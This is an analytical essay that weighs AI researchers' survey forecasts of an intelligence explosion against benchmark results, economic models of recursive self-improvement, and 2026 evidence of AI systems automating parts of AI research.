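On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but the theorem-proving milestone also requires a model to choose its own problems and produce results that a top journal would accept, routinely and without human help. If journals accept many of these papers, the forecast for this milestone was almost two decades too late.

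A single milestone arriving early doesn't refute a forecast, because a researcher who gives it an even chance by 2045 may also give it a 10% chance by 2026, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, half of the milestones should arrive before the dates by which they were given an even chance.

That test is only fair for dates that have passed. In 2026, we can see whether a milestone forecast for 2045 has arrived early, but not whether it will arrive late. Picking striking successes from the 2023 list will therefore make researchers look too cautious. Of the two 2016 forecasts in the table, one gave a date that was too late and the other a date that was too early. They suggest that researchers underestimated progress with language and overestimated progress with robots, though two milestones are very weak evidence.

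### Recent forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts about benchmarks can be checked sooner, and LEAP's experts have predicted too little progress on several. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%, and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

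However, a reader pointed out below the institute's article that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast for 2030 was still far too low, because it was for the best score achieved by then, which can no longer be below 33%.

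A second forecast was nearly reached while the survey was still open. The research organisation METR rates models by the length of software task they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

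The median expert also gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that this measure doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would rise from 3.1 to 8 hours in less than six months, reaching 8 hours in late 2026. The extrapolation could fail, but experts would have had to expect a sharp slowdown to forecast 2030.

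Mathematics followed a similar course. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030, up from 19%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the harder fourth tier in September 2026, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. LEAP's question covers the original version of the easier tiers, so this result doesn't formally settle it, but the forecast now looks much too low.

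Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through the AI Digest newsletter and social media, predicted developments in 2025. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought the chance of it having an extremely bad outcome was above 10%.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
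| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Even this enthusiastic group underestimated two benchmark scores and predicted only about half the actual revenue. The one benchmark score it clearly overestimated, on SWE-bench Verified, may have been lowered partly by faulty tests. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the total, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84%.

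### Why milestones are a weak test of what follows HLMI

A good record on milestones would support the answers about an intelligence explosion only if believers and sceptics had predicted different milestones. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the theory is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance. AI then passes a coding test, which she had considered 60% likely if an explosion is coming and 50% likely if it isn't. The result multiplies her odds by 1.2, which raises her estimate to only 34%. Sceptics can expect rapid gains on coding tests as readily as believers, because their doubts are about scarce computing power and research judgement.

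In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other respondents did, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Some forecasters expect fast gains on benchmarks but still think HLMI will take decades, because they think benchmarks measure little of what it requires. For instance, RE-Bench problems give quick and clear feedback, unlike much real research.

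People may also agree about how fast AI will progress but disagree about its consequences. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they have different beliefs about how soon it will arrive. Economic effects are a different subject from an intelligence explosion, but predicting either requires more than knowing when highly capable AI will arrive.

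Forecasters can predict a benchmark by extending a trend that already has several data points, but no such trend exists for the years after HLMI. The Speed-up question is about whether the trend itself will change, and forecasters who are good at extending trends may have no special skill at predicting when one will change.

Experts' past underestimates of progress do not clearly justify raising their 20% chance of a speed-up within two years of HLMI. The two years begin when HLMI arrives, so a researcher could predict HLMI twenty years too late and still be right about what follows. The errors would matter more if they had a common cause, such as a general habit of underestimating how quickly improvements build on one another. The benchmark results are compatible with that explanation, but also with simpler ones, such as companies spending more on training than forecasters expected.

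## What the answers imply for fast takeoff

Many AI researchers take the idea behind a fast takeoff seriously, but the surveys are weak evidence that one will happen. A fast takeoff requires AI to take over AI research and each gain to speed up later research enough to keep progress accelerating. The acceleration also has to extend to abilities in general, not only those used in AI research. The Superiority question comes closest to covering all of this, and the median author's answer for the two years after HLMI is 10%.

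### What agreement among researchers can establish

Some researchers who publish at machine learning's leading venues take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, so it is not a fringe belief. In 2023, 53% of the respondents who received the Argument question put the argument's chance of being broadly correct above 40%. Only 15% of the authors contacted took the survey, but even if everyone who didn't reply would have put the chance at 40% or lower, about 8% of those contacted, a small minority, would still be above 40%.

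It is harder to say whether the researchers' opinion is evidence about what will happen. No AI researcher has ever seen what follows HLMI, so they can't check their forecasts against outcomes as weather forecasters do every day. Grace and colleagues write that experts in a subject have often forecast poorly, and that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents.

The subject also lies partly outside the respondents' field. Whether a feedback loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists study this, but a specialist in computer vision has no particular reason to know about it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

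One argument for trusting the surveys is that AI researchers know better than any economist what holds AI research up. A researcher who waits three weeks for a training run has direct evidence about the shortage of chips. But researchers' experience is with small changes, such as one more colleague or a few more chips, while an intelligence explosion would involve the equivalent of thousands of extra colleagues. Economists can't settle the matter either, because they need figures for their models that AI companies keep private. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems for research.

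Nor has any other group shown that it forecasts AI better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions settled so far. It therefore seems reasonable to give researchers' opinions some weight, and the effect depends on how much. Suppose a sceptic's own reasoning gives a 2% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI, and she gives a quarter of the weight to the survey's median of 20%:

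0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%

Her estimate more than triples but stays low. The same rule lowers a believer's estimate from 80% to 65%, so the survey counts against both confident belief and confident dismissal. A quarter may be too much weight to give the survey, because respondents share their sources, and three hundred people who have heard the same famous argument provide less evidence than three hundred who reached their views independently.

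### Why the explosion answers hardly moved

Between 2016 and 2023, the pooled forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the median answers to the questions about an intelligence explosion hardly changed. On those questions, respondents may be expressing a general attitude to the idea rather than responding to evidence.

The contrast comes almost entirely from the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the HLMI date moved by 13 years. From 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date moved by only a year, so both sets of answers barely changed.

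A median can also stay the same when opinion changes, especially if people answer in round numbers or pick from five bands. The estimated means on the Argument question, which are more sensitive, were 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. The sampling error on the difference is about four points either way, so a rise of more than about three points is unlikely, and opinion on the argument therefore stayed almost the same.

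That could be reasonable, because the explosion questions are conditional and ChatGPT was mainly evidence about how soon capable machines might arrive. The evidence about what happens afterwards was mixed. Language models began to write useful code, which made automated research easier to imagine, but they also needed enormous amounts of computing power, the constraint sceptics mention most.

The spread of answers was nearly the same in 2023 as in 2016, even though largely different people gave them. The median participant in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it after the 2016 survey. The answers therefore didn't stay the same because individuals kept their opinions. The field may pass on a standard attitude to newcomers, or the question itself may produce the spread, since people who have never thought about an argument may scatter their answers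 around the middle of whatever scale they see.

The HLMI date doesn't perfectly track the evidence either. It moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of those dates moved later. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks carried over from the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys. If researchers had based the HLMI date on progress in particular tasks, the HLMI and task dates should have moved more alike. Part of the shift in HLMI dates may reflect the excitement about AI in 2023.

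The steady answers about an explosion therefore show neither that researchers ignored evidence nor that their views held up against repeated tests. Three rounds with the same medians are only slightly better evidence for an explosion than one round would be.

### When the clock starts

The Speed-up and Superiority questions count time from HLMI, but the feedback loop could begin earlier. In the 2023 forecasts, the date by which AI has an even chance of being able to write a high-quality machine-learning paper is five years before the equivalent date for HLMI. The Argument question also sets a five-year limit, so an explosion that began with automated papers could be over by the time machines had mastered tasks such as surgery and plumbing. It would probably also bring HLMI forward.

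The head start may be shorter than these dates suggest. The paper milestone requires an AI to take a one-sentence research question, run a study, and write it up to the standard of a leading conference. A person still chooses the question, and many interviewees expected good ideas to be harder for AI to produce than to carry out. A task also counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, so AI might not be writing papers by the predicted date.

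The date given in 2016 for automating the whole job of AI researcher is ten years after HLMI, which seems to contradict this order. This is probably because people give much later dates for occupations than for tasks. The contradiction disappears when tasks are compared only with tasks and occupations only with occupations. The task of writing a machine-learning paper comes before HLMI, and the job of AI researcher can't be automated after full automation of labour, which includes it.

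Expectations about this job have changed more than those about other jobs. Of the four occupations in the survey, AI researcher is the only one whose predicted date was earlier in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. The dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers all moved later. A chart by Grace and colleagues ranks milestones by how far their dates moved between 2022 and 2023, and AI researcher falls between HLMI (13 years) and full automation of labour (48 years). Its date therefore moved between 13 and 48 years earlier in little over a year. Respondents now expected the premise of the Argument question, that AI does nearly all research and development, to be met much sooner, yet opinion of the argument did not change.

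Respondents skipped the question about when AI researchers' work could be automated more than any other. About 90% of those asked for a number of years gave one, compared with an average of 96% across the survey. Some may have found it hard to imagine their own profession ending.

The loop might also become self-amplifying well before AI can do the whole job. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number measures the strength of the feedback against the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose an improvement worth one point leads to 0.8 points in the next development cycle, then 0.64, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero and add up to five points. If each cycle instead passes on 1.2 times the gain, the tenth cycle after the first improvement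 alone brings more than six points, and the gains keep growing.

In this model, the number can pass 1 at any level of capability, and before anyone notices an acceleration. At 1.01, the gains would take about 70 cycles to double. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because companies keep buying more chips. HLMI is therefore a poor point from which to start timing the speed-up. A respondent who expects the speed-up ten years before HLMI has no clear way to say so on a question about the two years after it.

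### What extra researchers would add

Automated researchers would increase research effort much faster than the supply of chips. AI Impacts asked a question that bears on how much that would help. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

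In 2023, respondents thought that AI progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and the least if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. This weakens the case for a fast takeoff driven by software, because automated researchers would mainly add research effort and improve algorithms. But respondents thought that all five inputs they were asked about had made a substantial difference. Grace and colleagues conclude that the answers are evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

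"Half" also means something different for computing costs than for researcher effort. In the earlier rounds, the alternative to a 20-fold fall in hardware costs was a fivefold fall, which is roughly half as large on a logarithmic scale. With the smaller fall, computing would have cost four times as much at the end of the decade as it actually did, and about twice as much on average over the decade. Researcher effort would have been half its real level throughout.

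How much more hardware matters than research effort depends partly on how respondents read the question. If they were thinking of the end of the decade, a fair comparison with hardware would cut research effort to a quarter, not half. Applying the 2016 answer of 30% less progress to each of the two halvings gives 51% less, almost the same as that year's 50% for hardware. The 2022 answer of 25% gives 44%, compared with 60% for hardware. If respondents were thinking of the average over the decade, the original comparison is fair and hardware matters much more.

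An even larger problem is that the question removes researchers, while automation would add them. Two accounts of research can agree about the effect of losing half the staff and disagree completely about the effect of adding more. In one account, every doubling of effort multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor. In the other, some of the time goes on waiting for experiments, and extra researchers can't shorten it:

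speed of progress = 1 ÷ (⅓ ÷ researchers + ⅔)

Here "researchers" means the number of researchers as a multiple of today's number. A third of the time depends on researchers, and two-thirds depends on chips. Both accounts match the 2022 median answer, which was that half the effort would produce 25% less progress.

| Research effort | Speed if every doubling helps equally | Speed if experiments take two-thirds of the time |
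|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Today's | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 900 times | 17 | 1.5 |

With 900 times the effort, progress would be 17 times as fast on one account and 1.5 times as fast on the other. The five company researchers who considered that case gave estimates across almost exactly this range. The survey answer doesn't show which account is right, so it neither supports nor rules out a tenfold acceleration.

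Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their research managers a more useful question: how much more progress would they make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice both? They call this a cheap substitute for experiments that give teams random amounts of staff and chips. But doubling may be too small a change to distinguish the two accounts. In the table, the accounts give 1.33 and 1.2 for twice the researchers, and managers' guesses would probably be too rough to show that difference. For ten times the researchers, the figures are 2.6 and 1.4.

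Some respondents may also have misread the existing question, as Grace and colleagues suspect from the many answers of 0% and 100%. Taken literally, 0% means that an input made no difference, and 100% means that all progress depended on it. But a person who believed that progress would have been the same without the input might have written 100%, meaning 100% of what actually happened. If several people did that, the reported averages count some respondents who thought the input mattered least as if they thought it mattered most.

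### Belief in an explosion and expectations of harm

Grace and colleagues report researchers' answers about an intelligence explosion separately from their answers about extinction. They don't say in the main text of either version of their 2023 results whether the people who gave high answers to one also gave high answers to the other, as is often assumed.

The anonymised data could show whether people who find the argument likely give a different probability to an extremely bad outcome than people who find it unlikely. In 2023 everyone received the Value question, including the 299 people who answered the Argument question. About 87 of those people called the argument likely or quite likely, and about 140 called it unlikely or quite unlikely. Comparing the two groups would reveal any large difference but might miss a difference of two or three percentage points.

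Researchers who expect an intelligence explosion could be more pessimistic than others or more optimistic. They may think a sudden explosion would leave no time to correct mistakes, or that it would cure diseases within a few years. Perhaps most likely, they give higher probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes and lower ones to everything in between, in which case their balance of good and bad outcomes could match everyone else's.

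Other studies give only indirect evidence. LEAP's experts associated faster progress with a higher risk of catastrophe, but this compares the same people's views of two possible futures, not the views of two groups. In the London survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but AGI can arrive without an intelligence explosion.

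### Signs of a feedback loop in 2026

When the 2023 respondents answered, there was little automated AI research to observe. By 2026 some companies were publishing figures on it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In the documentation for its Mythos Preview model, the company put its staff's productivity gain at roughly four times. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

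These are mostly companies' own figures or people's estimates of their own productivity, and they measure different things. A programmer who merges eight times as many lines of code may write longer programs, fix more of the AI's mistakes or spend the time saved on less valuable work. Coding is also only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, the research as a whole becomes 1.6 times as fast.

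Even complete automation would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, but Cunningham and colleagues use his claim as an example of a common mistake. If each advance makes the next one hard enough to find, or if chips run short, progress can slow even though machines do all the work.

They try to measure whether today's loop is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. The loop has to satisfy this condition:

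return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The team estimates that efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time training becomes 2.7 times as efficient. For the condition to hold, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

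Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the strength of the loop 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration. The loop would still amplify a 1% increase in research effort from outside, adding a further 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The team also thinks the 9% has been rising, and it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

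The verdict depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Putting them into the condition in turn, with everything else unchanged, gives different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | The first stage of training, for the largest models | 18% |
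| 3 times (the team's choice) | The first stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests, which would raise the threshold again. The 9% may also be too high if the engineers exaggerated in their reports. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and so creates a slower loop that adds to the research loop. At most, the estimate supports the conclusion that the loop is probably below the threshold but could be close to it.

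Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts that stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Acceleration may also stay narrow. AI could become extraordinarily good at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at running a hospital. The Argument and Speed-up questions are about technological progress in general, so narrow acceleration wouldn't meet the criteria in either.

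An experiment by the company Weco AI tests part of the loop directly. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rewrite the code of a research agent, meaning the instructions, memory and search methods around a language model. The language models stayed the same. They kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better on research tasks, judged by results it couldn't see while working.

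In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The best version also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, one of them in weather forecasting. Two further runs produced two and four successful rewrites.

These results support the claim that AI can improve AI research tools. They are weaker evidence of acceleration. An intelligence explosion depends on better researchers producing better researchers, but in the eight-day run the staff's agent proposed all the rewrites, and the agent being improved proposed none. When the team put an improved agent in charge, that agent found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show that it was better at this than the staff's agent, and more runs would have cost too much.

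The wider literature has a similar gap. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, nearly all of which describe systems that improve against a fixed outside standard while people check the results. Very few describe systems that improve themselves without human review, and even fewer describe systems that can change their own definition of "better". Self-improvement also works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, which fits a narrow acceleration.

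Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the review can't show what happens inside the leading companies. They repeat Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, but they don't treat it as evidence. Anthropic also said that people still had to choose which problems were worth working on.

Some people with inside knowledge, such as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, have taken a public position by co-writing Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper. Because its co-authors were chosen, the paper can't show how common their view is, as a survey can. But it gives reasons that others can check, which a survey answer of "about even chance" doesn't.
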